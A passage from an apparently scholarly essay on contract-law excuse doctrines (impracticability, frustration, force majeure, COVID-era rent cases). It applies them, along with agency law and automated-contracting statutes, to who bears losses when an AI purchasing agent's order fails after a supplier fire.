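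Both Camero and Johnston mention a case from the 2008 financial crisis that fits this argument. The developer of the Chicago Spire, a planned 2,000-foot tower, had borrowed start-up money from Bank of America on condition that it prove by November 1, 2008 that it had a construction loan. It had sold 30 percent of the building but could not get the loan, and blamed an "unforeseeable and unprecedented economic downturn". Few people had foreseen such a deep crisis, but the loan agreement was about whether the developer would find finance, and developers had failed to find finance before. Johnston lists the case among several in which courts refused an excuse on roughly this ground.

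The argument is weaker when the loss lies far outside the range the parties had in mind. A seller that bases its price on twenty years of costs has charged something for the risk that costs double, but probably nothing for the risk that they rise twentyfold, and it seems a stretch to say that the buyer paid it to bear that second risk. Prance made a similar objection to reading a fixed price as a promise to absorb every conceivable change. Triantis's point still places the burden on the party seeking an excuse to explain why its loss was different in kind from the losses it agreed to bear, and an unusual cause is not enough.

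Victor Goldberg's criticism of excuse starts instead from the parties' reason for fixing a price. If they wanted protection against market movements, excusing a party because the market moved defeats the purpose of the contract. He is more willing to accept an excuse when an event stops one seller from performing but doesn't change the market price. The buyer can then buy the goods elsewhere at about the contract price, so a promise of damages was worth little to it, and the parties might reasonably leave it out. The importer's fire fits this case only partly, because it stopped one seller but the other sellers charge 30 percent more.

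### What a fixed commitment is worth

Johnston builds on Goldberg's approach. He compares a contract for future delivery with waiting to buy or sell at the price of the day. Suppose the future price is equally likely to be $50 or $100. A cautious buyer might agree today to pay $80, $5 more than the average, to avoid the risk of paying $100, and a cautious seller might accept less than $75 to avoid the risk of getting $50. A contract at $75 makes both better off. It also encourages them to invest in the deal, since neither has to worry about how price changes will affect the return.

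The benefit shrinks if the court may not enforce the contract. In Johnston's example, the buyer has a contract at $75, and there is a 50 percent chance that the market price will be $100. If it is, the seller has a 50 percent chance of escaping the contract. The buyer therefore has a one in four chance of paying $100, which raises its expected price to $81.25. A cautious buyer will value the contract as if the price were higher still. If the seller could escape whenever the market price was high, the contract would be worth nothing to the buyer.

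Other events raise one seller's costs without moving the market. Johnston would refuse an excuse for these too, but here his reason is that each party is normally best placed to control its own costs. He imagines a farmer who borrows to plant a crop and chooses between ordinary seed and a drought-resistant kind. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose the chance of drought is 50 percent and the loan repayment is $60. A field of resistant seed yields $120 in any weather, while ordinary seed yields $200 in a good year and nothing in a drought. A farmer who must always repay, and who cares only about her average income, plants only resistant seed and makes $60 a year after repaying the loan.

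Now suppose a court cancels the debt whenever a drought leaves her with a crop worth less than $60. She does best by planting just under half the field with resistant seed. In a drought she keeps a crop worth almost $60 and repays nothing. In a good year she clears about $100. Her average income rises to nearly $80, the average crop falls from $120 to $110, and the lender is repaid only half the time. Johnston cites evidence of a similar effect outside the courts. Francis Annan and Wolfram Schlenker found that American farmers with federal crop insurance have less incentive to adapt to extreme heat.

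This borrower differs from the farmer in Richard Posner's coal opinion, who sold a crop in advance and lost it to blight. The loss of the crop gave that farmer enough incentive to take precautions, and the excuse removed only the damages. The borrower's excuse gives her back money, up to the amount of the loan, in exactly the years when her precautions would have mattered.

Johnston also argues that parties can replace a default that excuses nobody more easily than one that grants excuses freely. If the law excuses nobody, a seller that wants a release for fires has to ask for one and accept a lower price. The buyer learns from the request that fires are possible and can plan for them. If the law grants excuses freely, a buyer that wants a firm promise can write that no event will release the seller. But the seller will argue later that no contract is complete and that reasonable parties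 would have wanted an exception for what happened, and some judges will agree.

Johnston claims more than his formal proof establishes. In the proof, the court is equally likely to enforce the contract whether the market price is high or low, so non-enforcement only adds uncertainty, which a cautious buyer dislikes. An excuse that reliably protected a fragile seller at the expense of a robust buyer could reduce the total burden of risk, as in Sykes's model. Johnston's case against excuse depends on his view that judges will apply it in the wrong cases. That view is plausible, but the proof has no bearing on it.

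Johnston would also reverse the two classic English cases. He thinks the owners of the Surrey music hall should have paid the £58 that the hirers claimed for advertising and preparation, because the owners had fire insurance and the fire apparently began when a plumber left a flame unattended. In *Krell v. Henry* he relies on Goldberg's research. The £75 rent was about one and a half times the average annual income per head, which suggests that Henry meant to resell the view, and insurers had sold thousands of policies against a cancelled coronation. Krell could not have backed out if demand for rooms on the route had soared, so Johnston sees no reason to excuse Henry because demand collapsed.

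Richard Posner also approved of the result in *Krell* for economic reasons, since the owner could let the rooms again on the new date. Two economic analyses of one short contract have thus produced opposite answers, depending on whether the analyst gives more weight to the owner's chance to relet or to the customer's access to insurance. Richard Posner's son, Eric Posner (2003), complained in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades* that this is typical of the whole field. Simple models make clear predictions that do not match the law. Later models add the missing variables, but their answers then depend on quantities that no court can measure. He traces this pattern in the literature on expectation damages. Economists first thought these damages were efficient because they lead a seller to perform only when performance is worth its cost. Others then pointed out that the parties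 can renegotiate, that full damages encourage too much reliance, and that courts may misjudge what the goods are worth to the buyer.

Defenders of the strict default can cite Eric Posner's pessimism, although he offers it as a reason to doubt economic models in general and recommends no alternative. His criticism applies to Sykes and Johnston as much as to Richard Posner and Rosenfield. Still, a judge who cannot measure the relevant quantities will find it easier to apply a rule that does not depend on them.

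### The COVID-19 cases

During the pandemic, many legal scholars argued that courts should excuse people from contracts that the lockdowns had disrupted. Courts generally refused in the decisions Johnston found, most of which concerned commercial rent. In one, the clothing company Gap had closed two New York stores and stopped paying rent on them. The court rejected its claim of frustration for two reasons. Gap had used the stores for curbside pickup and online orders, so the leases still had some value. And one clause of the lease mentioned government controls in a public emergency, so the parties could not call such controls wholly unforeseeable. The second reason is close to Triantis's argument, because the parties had thought about the category of event that hurt them even though they hadn't named this virus.

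The force majeure clauses that released tenants from their rent were usually badly drafted. Many clauses covered government orders but required the tenant to pay rent regardless, and the courts enforced that requirement. A few decisions granted an excuse under the default doctrines. Johnston attributes these decisions to confused versions of the doctrines in some states and to judges who misunderstood how an excuse affects the value of a contract.

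The clearest figures come from New York, where the leading decision is *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987). A company had leased an empty supermarket to use as a roller-skating rink and promised to carry $1 million of liability insurance. Insurance then became hard to get, and the company could find only $500,000 of cover. The court refused to excuse the company because it could have guarded against the problem in the contract. Johnston found 195 later New York cases that cite or discuss the decision. The court excused a party in only one of them, where performance would have broken a court order against contact between the parties to a family dispute. He found no decision since 1987 that excused a party for frustration under New York law.

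One in 195 is very few, though it is not a success rate, since a judge may cite *Kel Kim* for other reasons. A more serious limitation is that we can learn little about sellers from rent cases. A lockdown does not stop a tenant from transferring money, so impossibility and impracticability were unlikely to excuse the rent, and frustration requires an almost total loss of value. A supplier whose factory the government had closed would have had a better argument. Johnston himself accepts that an order forbidding performance is an excuse even in New York.

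Even when courts refused to excuse tenants, landlords bore part of the loss. The share of retailers up to date with their rent fell from 91 to 54 percent in the first month of restrictions, and landlords facing empty buildings began to renegotiate. One property adviser alone obtained reductions on 9,550 leases, worth $1.7 billion. As many as half of all retailers may have received some reduction during 2020. Johnston thinks the system should work this way, with the court enforcing the contract and the parties adjusting it. But large chains led the renegotiation, and he acknowledges that small businesses bore most of the cost.

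Insurance did not help the small firms much either. Only 30 to 40 percent of small and medium-sized firms had business interruption insurance. Most of those that claimed for the lockdowns lost, because their policies required physical damage to the premises. Where courts ruled on the merits, insurers won 191 of 237 cases in state courts and 715 of 741 in federal courts. Johnston replies that separate pandemic cover had been on sale for years. The Wimbledon tennis tournament had paid about $32 million in premiums for it and received $141 million in 2020. But few other firms had bought it, and the argument that promisors can always insure is less persuasive when so many of them did not know what their policies covered.

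Johnston also writes that no judicial opinion has ever applied Posner and Rosenfield's test. In the Northern Indiana coal case, Richard Posner described excuse as a way to shift risk to the better bearer and used that idea to explain older cases. But he decided the dispute on the fixed price and never compared the two companies' costs of insurance or prevention. Johnston is therefore right if "applied" means that the test produced the result, though courts have not ignored the test. Posner's choice of a simpler ground in a case that suited his own test is some reason to doubt the test's usefulness to courts.

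### What firms put in their contracts

If Posner and Rosenfield are right about what commercial parties want, the parties' contracts should show some sign of it. Benoliel looked for one in 1,926 commercial contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He expected to find little, because the economic test is expensive to apply and its results are uncertain. Most of the contracts did not adopt it. According to Bayern's review in Jotwell, a majority left the traditional legal default in place. The review adds that none of the minority that replaced the default expressly used the superior risk bearer formula, and few contained terms that seemed consistent with it.

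Bayern concludes that sophisticated firms seem content with the traditional rule, including its vagueness and its openness to noneconomic considerations. He also offers a theoretical explanation. Parties have many concerns besides the cost of bearing a particular risk, which makes it very hard to predict what they would want the law to do about an unexpected event.

However, a contract's silence is hard to interpret. Drafting a clause about a remote event takes lawyers' time, and a firm with no view on the default may leave the clause out because it would cost more than it is worth. Even if silence does mean that firms are satisfied with the default, what it shows about their preferences depends on what they thought the default was. Bayern takes it to be a flexible standard. Johnston thinks that in practice it is a refusal to excuse anyone, so for him the same silence would show that firms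 like strict promises. Posner and Rosenfield thought that judges were already reaching roughly the results that their test recommends, which would mean that firms that kept the default were in effect accepting the test. The contracts alone don't show which of these views is right.

The formula itself is also unlikely to appear in a contract. Two parties who agree with Posner and Rosenfield know which of them is the superior risk bearer, so they can simply write that the seller bears the risk of fire. Benoliel's finding that few of the clauses even seemed consistent with the theory is harder to explain away. For example, the typical force majeure clause releases a seller after a fire, even if the fire was in the seller's own warehouse and the seller was best placed to prevent it.

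Defenders of the theory can fall back on the claim that it describes what courts should do, whatever contracts say. Calabresi's argument about accidents never depended on what drivers would have agreed to, and a judge might likewise place contract losses on the party that can bear them more cheaply because doing so reduces waste. This position is coherent, but it gives up part of the theory's appeal, which was that Posner and Rosenfield could say they were only giving the parties their own bargain. That is harder to say about firms that had lawyers, could choose their terms freely, and mostly chose terms other than those the theory would supply.

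Firms' choices of governing law also offer weak support for the strict default. Johnston cites a study by Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller of almost 3,000 contracts from securities filings in 2002. Excluding mergers, about half of the contracts that specified a governing law used New York's. These firms could have picked a state that excuses performance more readily. But they may have chosen New York for its experienced judges or settled commercial law, without ever thinking about excuse.

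Force majeure clauses can be read in two opposite ways. Karl Llewellyn, who led the drafting of the UCC's rules on sales, thought their widespread use showed that most business people assume they will be released when certain events make performance impracticable. Camero shows from his notes and the official comments that he wanted section 2-615 to make excuses easier to get, and she criticizes the courts for frustrating that aim. Johnston agrees that this was the aim but is glad the courts ignored it. He thinks force majeure clauses show that parties who want a release can write one, and that those who didn't should not be given one. Camero has the better argument about the statute's purpose, but neither offers more than an inference from the same clauses about what commercial parties want.

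### The importer under a strict default

None of these authors discusses AI agents, so what follows is an inference. If the provider promised the importer 500 units for $40,000, a court that followed Johnston would make the provider pay the extra $12,000. The court would not need to know whether the agent had checked for a backup supplier or how many other orders the provider handles. If the provider promised only a working system, and the system worked, the importer would bear the loss. The outcome would depend almost entirely on the provider's promise, which in practice means its terms of service.

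The strict default sometimes puts the loss on the party that bears it at greater cost. In the earlier illustration where the provider's cost of bearing risk was $35 per order, the total cost was $44 if the importer bore the loss and $48 if the provider did, so a court that held the provider to its promise would waste $4 an order. But the provider can correct this itself by adding a release to its terms. It writes those terms once for 10,000 orders, so even an expensive clause adds very little to the cost of each order. An importer that buys once a year would pay far more per order to draft around a bad default. This is a good reason to make the provider ask for the release. Johnston assumes that the request would also teach the importer something, but that is less clear, because a clause in standard terms is easy to accept without reading.

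Even New York law leaves some room for an excuse on facts like the importer's. In *Canadian Industrial Alcohol v. Dunbar Molasses* (1932), a middleman had promised 1.5 million gallons of molasses from a particular refinery, which then produced too little. The court held the middleman liable because it had not secured a contract with the refinery for that amount, but added that it would have excused the middleman if the refinery had been destroyed. By that reasoning, a provider that had promised goods from the named supplier might escape liability after the warehouse fire, while one that had promised 500 units from any source would have to buy them at $52,000.

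## The case for shared assumptions and shared losses

The exception that the New York court allowed for a destroyed refinery is easier to understand as a judgment that both parties had assumed the refinery would still be there. It has little to do with who could have insured the refinery more cheaply. Several critics of Posner and Rosenfield start from this idea of a shared assumption. Unlike Johnston, they want to keep excuse, but they don't think courts should decide cases by searching for the party better able to bear the risk. Some would look at what the parties assumed, and others would have the parties divide the loss.

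### What both parties took for granted

Melvin Eisenberg defended excuse in a 2009 article that drew a hostile reply from Goldberg. His answer, *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* (Eisenberg 2010), restates what he calls the shared-assumption test. Under this test, a court should normally grant relief if the parties tacitly assumed that something was certain to happen, or certain not to happen, during the life of the contract, and the assumption turned out to be wrong. The error must also be one that would have been a ground for relief if the parties had written the assumption down.

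The music hall in *Taylor v. Caldwell* is an easy case for this test. If the contract had stated that the hall would be standing on the day of the first concert, a court would have released both sides after the fire. The parties left this out only because it seemed too obvious to write. In *CISG Article 79*, a study of the United Nations convention on international sales, Ishida (2018) quotes Eisenberg's view that shared tacit assumptions are "just as much a part of a contract as explicit terms".

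Eisenberg's test requires both sides to have been certain of the assumption they shared. Transatlantic Financing agreed to carry wheat to Iran when the Suez crisis was already under way, so neither side can have been certain that the canal would stay open. The company would probably have failed the test, and a judge could have reached that result without asking which side was better able to buy war insurance.

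Eisenberg, like Posner and Rosenfield, fills gaps in a contract with the term the parties would probably have agreed to. Posner and Rosenfield infer that term from the cost of bearing the risk, while Eisenberg infers it from what the parties thought they were doing. His evidence is easier to find at trial, since there are records of letters, prices and trade customs but none of the premium for a hypothetical insurance policy. But Triantis's manufacturer is a difficult case for him. It never imagined the war but did price the chance that its costs would double, so whether it relied on a false assumption depends on whether the court describes the event as the war or as the rise in costs.

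Eisenberg's second test, for large cost increases, partly avoids this problem. Under this bounded-risk test, as Ishida reports it, a court should relieve a promisor when a dramatic and unexpected rise in costs would cause a loss significantly greater than the parties would reasonably have expected the promisor to risk. Ishida applies similar reasoning to a case in which a painting is sold for $55,000 and the ship carrying it sinks. The painting survives in the hold, but raising it would cost an enormous sum. Ishida would release the seller even though the seller could still perform.

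The size of the loss therefore matters directly for Eisenberg, but not for Posner and Rosenfield. His test fits the decision to excuse Westinghouse from storing spent fuel, where the loss was several times the expected profit. How the test would apply to the importer is less clear. The extra $12,000 is 30 percent of the price of the goods, which is within the range of risk that many sellers accept. But if the provider earns a $100 fee on the order, the extra cost is 120 times that fee, and the importer could hardly have expected the provider to take that risk.

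*Contractual Accidents* (Procaccia 2008) offers some economic support for this approach. The usual economic models give the parties a complete list of possible events with a probability for each, so nothing unforeseen can happen in them. Procaccia instead assumes that the parties know their list may be incomplete. They can't prevent a missing event or estimate its probability or cost, but they can still have a preference about what should happen if one occurs. He argues that they would generally prefer to be released, much as existing law provides. Triantis would answer that a fixed price already covers the missing events, though that is hard to believe of the most extreme ones.

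### Judges who adjust the price

Halpern blames the failure of the efficiency model on what he calls problems of capacity and values. It requires more of courts than they can do, and it leaves out values that the parties hold. The first complaint resembles Camero's. The second would apply even if judges could measure every cost perfectly, because firms that have dealt with each other for years may care about fairness or preserving the relationship, as well as about who can insure more cheaply. Halpern describes a school of thought in which a contract is only the skeleton of such a relationship. On this view, a party that would gain by pure luck from an unexpected event may have a duty to agree to new terms.

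One American judge acted on something like this view in *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980). Alcoa had agreed to process aluminum ore for Essex for fifteen years at a price linked partly to an index of wholesale prices. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, electricity costs rose much faster than the index, and Alcoa projected further losses of more than $75 million by the end of the contract. Judge Teitelbaum found grounds for an excuse, but he kept the contract in force and wrote a new price term that divided the burden. One critic called the decision "a lonely monument on a bleak landscape", and later courts mostly ignored it, including Posner's in the coal case. Halpern thinks it had little influence because lawyers share no general theory of contract that would support it, though he asks for workable tools rather than another grand theory.

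The appeals court never ruled on the new price. It urged the parties to settle, and they did so shortly before the hearing. Halpern mentions the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay's suggestion that the decision and the uncertain appeal together worked as a kind of forced mediation.

International practice is more open to adjustment. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for commercial contracts, let a party in severe hardship ask for renegotiation. If that fails, a court may end or adapt the contract. A similar proposal for the United Nations sales convention failed in 1977, though Ishida argues that judges can reach the same result by interpreting the convention. In his example, the parties agree on a price of 50,000 in a currency that then loses half its value. He would have the buyer pay 100,000, and would release the seller if the buyer refused.

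Dividing a loss requires a principle for choosing the shares. In *Expectations, Loss Distribution and Commercial Impracticability*, Walt imagines a seller that promises a good for $1.00 when it costs 80 cents to make. The production cost then rises to $1.20 and the market price to $1.50. The seller could bear the whole 50-cent rise in the market price. It could instead bear only the 20 cents by which its cost exceeds the contract price, leaving 30 cents to the buyer, or each could bear 25 cents.

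Walt attributes the case for equal shares to an earlier writer, Harrison, who borrowed a method from the philosopher John Rawls. If the parties had to choose a rule without knowing which of them would suffer the loss, an equal split would limit the worst result for either to 25 cents. Walt rejects this because neither the UCC nor the cases support it, and because Rawls designed his method for the basic institutions of a society, not for individual sales. Equal shares also appeal only to parties that dislike risk, since a party that cared only about its average loss would be just as happy with a coin toss for the full 50 cents.

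Posner and Rosenfield considered a narrower kind of sharing, limited to money already spent in reliance on the contract. They rejected it because it would weaken each party's incentives, take some of the risk away from the party better able to bear it, and cost too much to administer.

### Why a pandemic differs from a fire

Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024) answer Posner and Rosenfield in *Excuse 2.0* by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A fire is a local (or idiosyncratic) risk, because a fire in one building usually doesn't affect whether another burns. A pandemic, a war or a deep recession is an economy-wide (or systematic) risk, which harms many people at once. They accept that looking for the superior risk bearer makes sense for local risks, but argue that it gives no answer for economy-wide ones.

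They apply the test one step at a time. Neither a landlord nor a tenant could have prevented COVID-19 or estimated its probability, since such events are too rare to produce much data. Insurers usually exclude them because the claims would all arrive together and could bankrupt the insurer. Pooling doesn't help either. A landlord with a thousand tenants can absorb the failure of a few, but if a court releases all of them in the same month, the landlord may fail too and cause its lenders to fail. The large firm that Posner and Rosenfield would often choose as the better risk bearer may therefore be the worse one.

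This goes slightly too far on insurance. Wimbledon had pandemic cover, and its insurers paid. But insurers could pay one tournament much more easily than every shop in the country, so the point holds for most firms even if a few can buy a policy. A more serious gap is that one party may still be better at limiting the damage. No tenant could stop the pandemic, but Gap could use its closed stores for curbside pickup, which its landlord could not have done for it. Bruce's emphasis on mitigation would still let a court compare how well each party could limit the losses.

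### Settling under a coin flip

Givati and colleagues defend the unpredictability of excuse, which most lawyers regard as a defect, instead of proposing a better test. During the pandemic, a Massachusetts court released a café from its rent while the government banned eating and drinking on the premises. The federal court in Gap's case refused relief on similar facts and under a similar clause. Givati and colleagues report that a New York court also released a daycare center that the state had ordered to close, which is hard to reconcile with Johnston's finding that New York courts have not excused anyone for frustration since 1987.

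In their model, the law is so unclear that each side has an even chance of winning in court. Suppose the provider promised the importer 500 units for $40,000, an economy-wide shock adds $12,000 to the cost, and the provider pleads an excuse. At trial, the importer would win $12,000 or nothing, so on average it expects to gain $6,000 and the provider expects to lose $6,000. If both care only about averages and neither is in danger of bankruptcy, they will settle for $6,000. Legal costs make a settlement easier to reach. If a trial would cost each side $1,000, both gain from any payment between $5,000 and $7,000.

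The danger of bankruptcy widens the range further. The table applies their formulas to invented figures. A party that goes bankrupt loses another $6,000 in legal fees and missed business, and a provider at risk of bankruptcy has only $10,000 to pay with.

| Who would go bankrupt after losing in court | Least the importer would accept | Most the provider would pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | $6,000 | $6,000 |
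| Only the provider | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Only the importer | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Either one | $2,000 | $8,000 |

In the last row, losing at trial would cost the provider its $10,000 plus $6,000 for the bankruptcy. It has an even chance of losing, so it would pay up to $8,000 to avoid the trial. The importer would collect $10,000 if it won and bear a $6,000 bankruptcy cost if it lost, an average gain of $2,000. If the importer needs at least $3,000 to pay its own debts, any settlement between $3,000 and $8,000 keeps both firms in business.

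Clear law would not have this effect in the model. If courts never granted an excuse, the importer could insist on the whole $10,000 and the provider would fail, while the importer would fail if courts always granted one. Either failure wastes $6,000. A trial under the coin flip wastes the same amount, because one firm fails whichever side wins, so the benefit comes entirely from settling.

Givati and colleagues object that a statute splitting every such loss equally, though it might seem simpler, would not adjust to what each party can afford. Under a fixed split, the provider would owe $6,000 even if it had only $5,000. In a negotiation, the importer would have to accept less, because a nearly insolvent provider has little to lose in court. This adjustment does not require a government office to collect information about either firm.

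The result depends heavily on the odds of an excuse. If the provider's chance were one in ten instead of one in two, the importer in the last row would refuse anything below $8,400, and if neither firm were in danger, they would settle for $10,800, so the provider would bear nine-tenths of the loss. The model therefore predicts very little sharing where courts almost never grant an excuse, as Johnston reports of New York. The uncertainty also may not last. Givati and colleagues note that once a jurisdiction has a precedent, the same side is likely to win almost all similar cases. They recommend that lawmakers leave the doctrine vague, but judges have to keep deciding cases, and each decision makes the next one easier to predict.

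### What happened to rents in 2020

Their evidence comes from the first year of the pandemic. New contract cases in state courts fell by about 39 percent in 2020, according to data from 24 states, and the number in federal courts hardly changed. Like Johnston, they report that close to half of retailers received rent reductions. Google searches for "frustration of purpose" rose sharply in the early months, which suggests that people knew about the doctrine while they were negotiating.

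These figures show that parties renegotiated on a large scale without going to court, but not that uncertainty about excuse was the reason. All kinds of civil litigation fell that year, though contract cases fell by more. Givati and colleagues claim that the doctrine made the parties share more of the loss, not that it reduced litigation, and they accept that many parties would have renegotiated without it.

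Johnston reads the same events in the opposite way, arguing that the rule in practice allowed no excuse and that landlords renegotiated because they feared empty buildings.

The coin-flip model leaves out Johnston's explanation. In the model, a creditor that enforces the contract collects everything the debtor has and loses nothing when the debtor fails. A real landlord loses a tenant, and in 2020 it could not easily find another, so it would have had a reason to lower the rent even if it had been certain to win in court. Comparing rent reductions in states with predictable and unpredictable law might separate the two explanations, but Givati and colleagues offer no such comparison. They show how unclear law could spread a loss, but their argument is weaker as an account of what caused the rent reductions.

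They do not recommend the same uncertainty for local losses. Firms can insure against a fire, and an easy excuse would give them less reason to do so. A party can also blame almost any failure to perform on local bad luck. And after a local loss, usually only one party is in danger of bankruptcy, so the other has less reason to compromise. In ordinary times, then, vague law mostly does harm, which they consider tolerable because few people plead an excuse.

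Two of the three had also proposed another theory, which does not treat excuse as a way of allocating risk. *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* (Givati and Kaplan 2022, published in final form in 2023) focuses on "avoidance investments", the effort and money that parties spend on escaping their obligations. A promisor facing a ruinous loss will presumably spend a great deal on finding a way out, and a court that releases it makes that spending unnecessary. If the purpose of excuse is to prevent that spending, a judge needs to ask how hard a party would fight to get out of the contract, rather than which party could have insured more cheaply.

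### If a port closes

Suppose a war closes the port that the named supplier and most of its competitors ship through, and 500 units again cost $12,000 more than the original price. The importer would be in a different position than after the warehouse fire. The analysis that follows is again an inference from contract law and assumes that the provider promised the goods.

The earlier reasons for choosing the provider are now much weaker. A backup supplier's goods would probably have been stuck at the same port, and charging an extra $60 on each of 10,000 orders a year raises only $600,000. If the closure affects 2,000 of those orders, the losses come to $24 million, which would take forty years of such charges to cover. The importer is not obviously better placed to bear the loss, since it too may be unable to buy insurance, and its customers may be short of money for the same reason.

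Givati and colleagues would see no superior risk bearer here and expect the two sides to settle. If both are solvent and the law is wholly unclear, each bears about $6,000. If 2,000 claims together threaten the provider with bankruptcy, the importer will probably have to accept less. Eisenberg's approach could fully excuse the provider if both sides had treated an open port as certain, or if the loss was far larger than anyone would have expected the provider to risk. Neither condition is likely to be met if the war was already in the news when the importer gave its instruction.

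However, a closed port falls between a fire and a pandemic. Some importers can use another port or buy from a domestic seller, and Wright thought that shipowners should insure against the hazards of war. When more of the goods can be rerouted or insured, it makes more sense to return to comparing the parties' costs.

Sharing also requires real doubt about who would win in court. A provider that writes terms of service for thousands of customers can remove that doubt by stating that the customer bears any price increase. If a court would enforce that clause, the provider has no reason to offer the importer anything. Each of the 2,000 importers would then bear its own $12,000 loss, including those that could not survive it.

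## The case for placing the loss on the person who gave the instruction

A clause that leaves every importer with its own $12,000 loss puts them in the same position as importers without an AI agent, even if it may look like the provider is taking advantage of its customers. If an importer's employee had phoned the supplier that morning, the warehouse would still have burned down and other sellers would still have charged $52,000, so delegating the order did not cause the loss. If the provider had to pay, the importer would gain protection against fires that it didn't have when it did its own buying.

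That may be good if the provider can supply the protection cheaply. The claim that it usually can't, and that the principal is the better risk bearer, is inferred from contract law and the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

### What the principal knows and controls

When an importer tells an AI agent to order 500 units, only the importer knows whether the goods will fill an urgent contract with a penalty for lateness or top up a half-full storeroom. The importer can use that knowledge to order early, keep spare stock or promise its customers less. The agent could ask about all this, but the importer would have little reason to answer carefully if someone else bore the loss.

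The importer also made the choices that exposed it to the fire. It picked the supplier, set the limit and left out any permission to buy elsewhere. Suppose two importers use the same provider. One buys from reliable suppliers and has an expected loss of $20 an order. The other saves $100 an order by using an unreliable supplier, which raises its expected loss to $300. If each bears its own losses, the second importer's $100 saving costs it an extra $280 in expected losses, so it will switch to a reliable supplier. If the provider bears the losses and charges both importers the average of $160, the second has no reason to switch, and each of its orders wastes $180. The first pays $160 for protection worth $20 and may leave. Calabresi warned of the same problem with insurers that do not sort their customers by risk.

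A provider could respond by charging more for orders from unreliable suppliers. It is better placed to do so than many insurers because every order names the supplier. But it can't see how much stock the importer holds or what the importer has promised to others.

Principals also decide how much to delegate and how closely to watch. An importer can insist on approving every order above $10,000, or let the agent buy freely and review the accounts once a month. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that under American law a principal may be liable for negligent selection if it picks an agent without reasonable checks and the agent harms a third party, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor the agent. When an AI agent passes parts of its task to other AI agents, they think a court would more likely treat the principal's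 failure as negligent supervision than as negligent selection. These duties protect outsiders, so they do not directly determine who bears the principal's own losses, but they rest on the idea that whoever chooses and oversees an agent can prevent some of the harm.

The principal also receives the gains, such as lower prices and saved staff time. If it kept those gains while the provider paid for every loss, it would delegate too many risky tasks, much as Wagner's store owner ordered too much merchandise when the builder covered his losses.

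Insurance gives the argument only limited support. A business may already have a policy that pays when its supplies fail, whoever placed the order. But the pandemic showed that many smaller firms have no such cover, and a policy that covers a fire at the importer's own premises may not cover one at a supplier's.

### Repaying an agent who loses money

Agency law has long put many of the costs of delegation on the principal. Section 8.14 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires a principal to indemnify, or reimburse, its agent for certain payments and losses. Unless their contract provides otherwise, the principal must cover payments that the agent had actual authority to make, payments that benefited the principal (unless the agent was meddling), and any loss that "fairly should be borne by the principal in light of their relationship".

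The Supreme Court of Mississippi adopted this rule in *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw* (2007). McCraw, an insurance agent, had sold one of the company's life insurance policies to a customer who later sued them both, alleging fraud among other things. The company refused to defend him. A jury awarded him $150,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge struck out the punitive award. The Supreme Court dropped its earlier test, which had required an agent to show that the principal had authorized the conduct and that the customer's suit was unfounded. It sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the company should fairly bear McCraw's loss, and limited any award to reasonable expenses he had incurred. He claimed $44,156.95 in legal fees and expenses.

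The court noted that the duty does not cover losses from unauthorized acts that did not benefit the principal, or losses that the agent's own wrongdoing alone caused. This is close to the order of Posner and Rosenfield's test, since the agent bears the losses it causes by misbehaving, which it can easily prevent, and the principal bears many of the rest. The resemblance is an inference, because the Restatement's rule refers to fairness and authority and does not mention the cost of insurance.

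Much therefore depends on what the principal authorized. Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, extends authority to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Suppose the importer had used a human buyer who paid the supplier $40,000 of his own money, as instructed, just before the fire. If the supplier went bankrupt without refunding him, the importer would have to repay the buyer. If the buyer had instead paid $52,000 to another seller, he would have broken an explicit limit, and his claim to the extra $12,000 would be much weaker. He might still recover it by showing that the purchase benefited the importer and that he was not meddling, or by relying on the authority that agents sometimes have in emergencies.

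### When software places the order

Someone must be bound by a purchase before anyone can decide who should bear its cost. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, settles this for purchases made by software. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under Massachusetts's version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did.

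UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' official comments count the acts of a person's software as that person's own. One example is a computer that orders goods automatically when stock runs low. The comments treat software as a tool with no will of its own, so its user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also recognized that artificial intelligence might one day let such programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

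The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings for the task and who benefited. These are largely the advantages that make the principal seem the better risk bearer. The guide's starting point is also that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the system's output.

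Article 8, an optional provision, softens this. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, if the importer's agent ordered 500,000 units instead of 500 from a small seller that knew the importer's usual orders, the seller could not hold the importer to the purchase. Under article 10, a party cannot escape liability for breaking a contract just because it used an automated system. The model law leaves the ordinary excuses in place, so a party whose performance has become impossible can still plead them.

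### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) had to decide whether to enforce trades that software had made at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 percent of the market-making on it, posting standing offers to buy and sell. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that collected prices from other exchanges. Without those prices, the program stopped posting new offers, and the old ones ran out over the next six days. The exchange's software then calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

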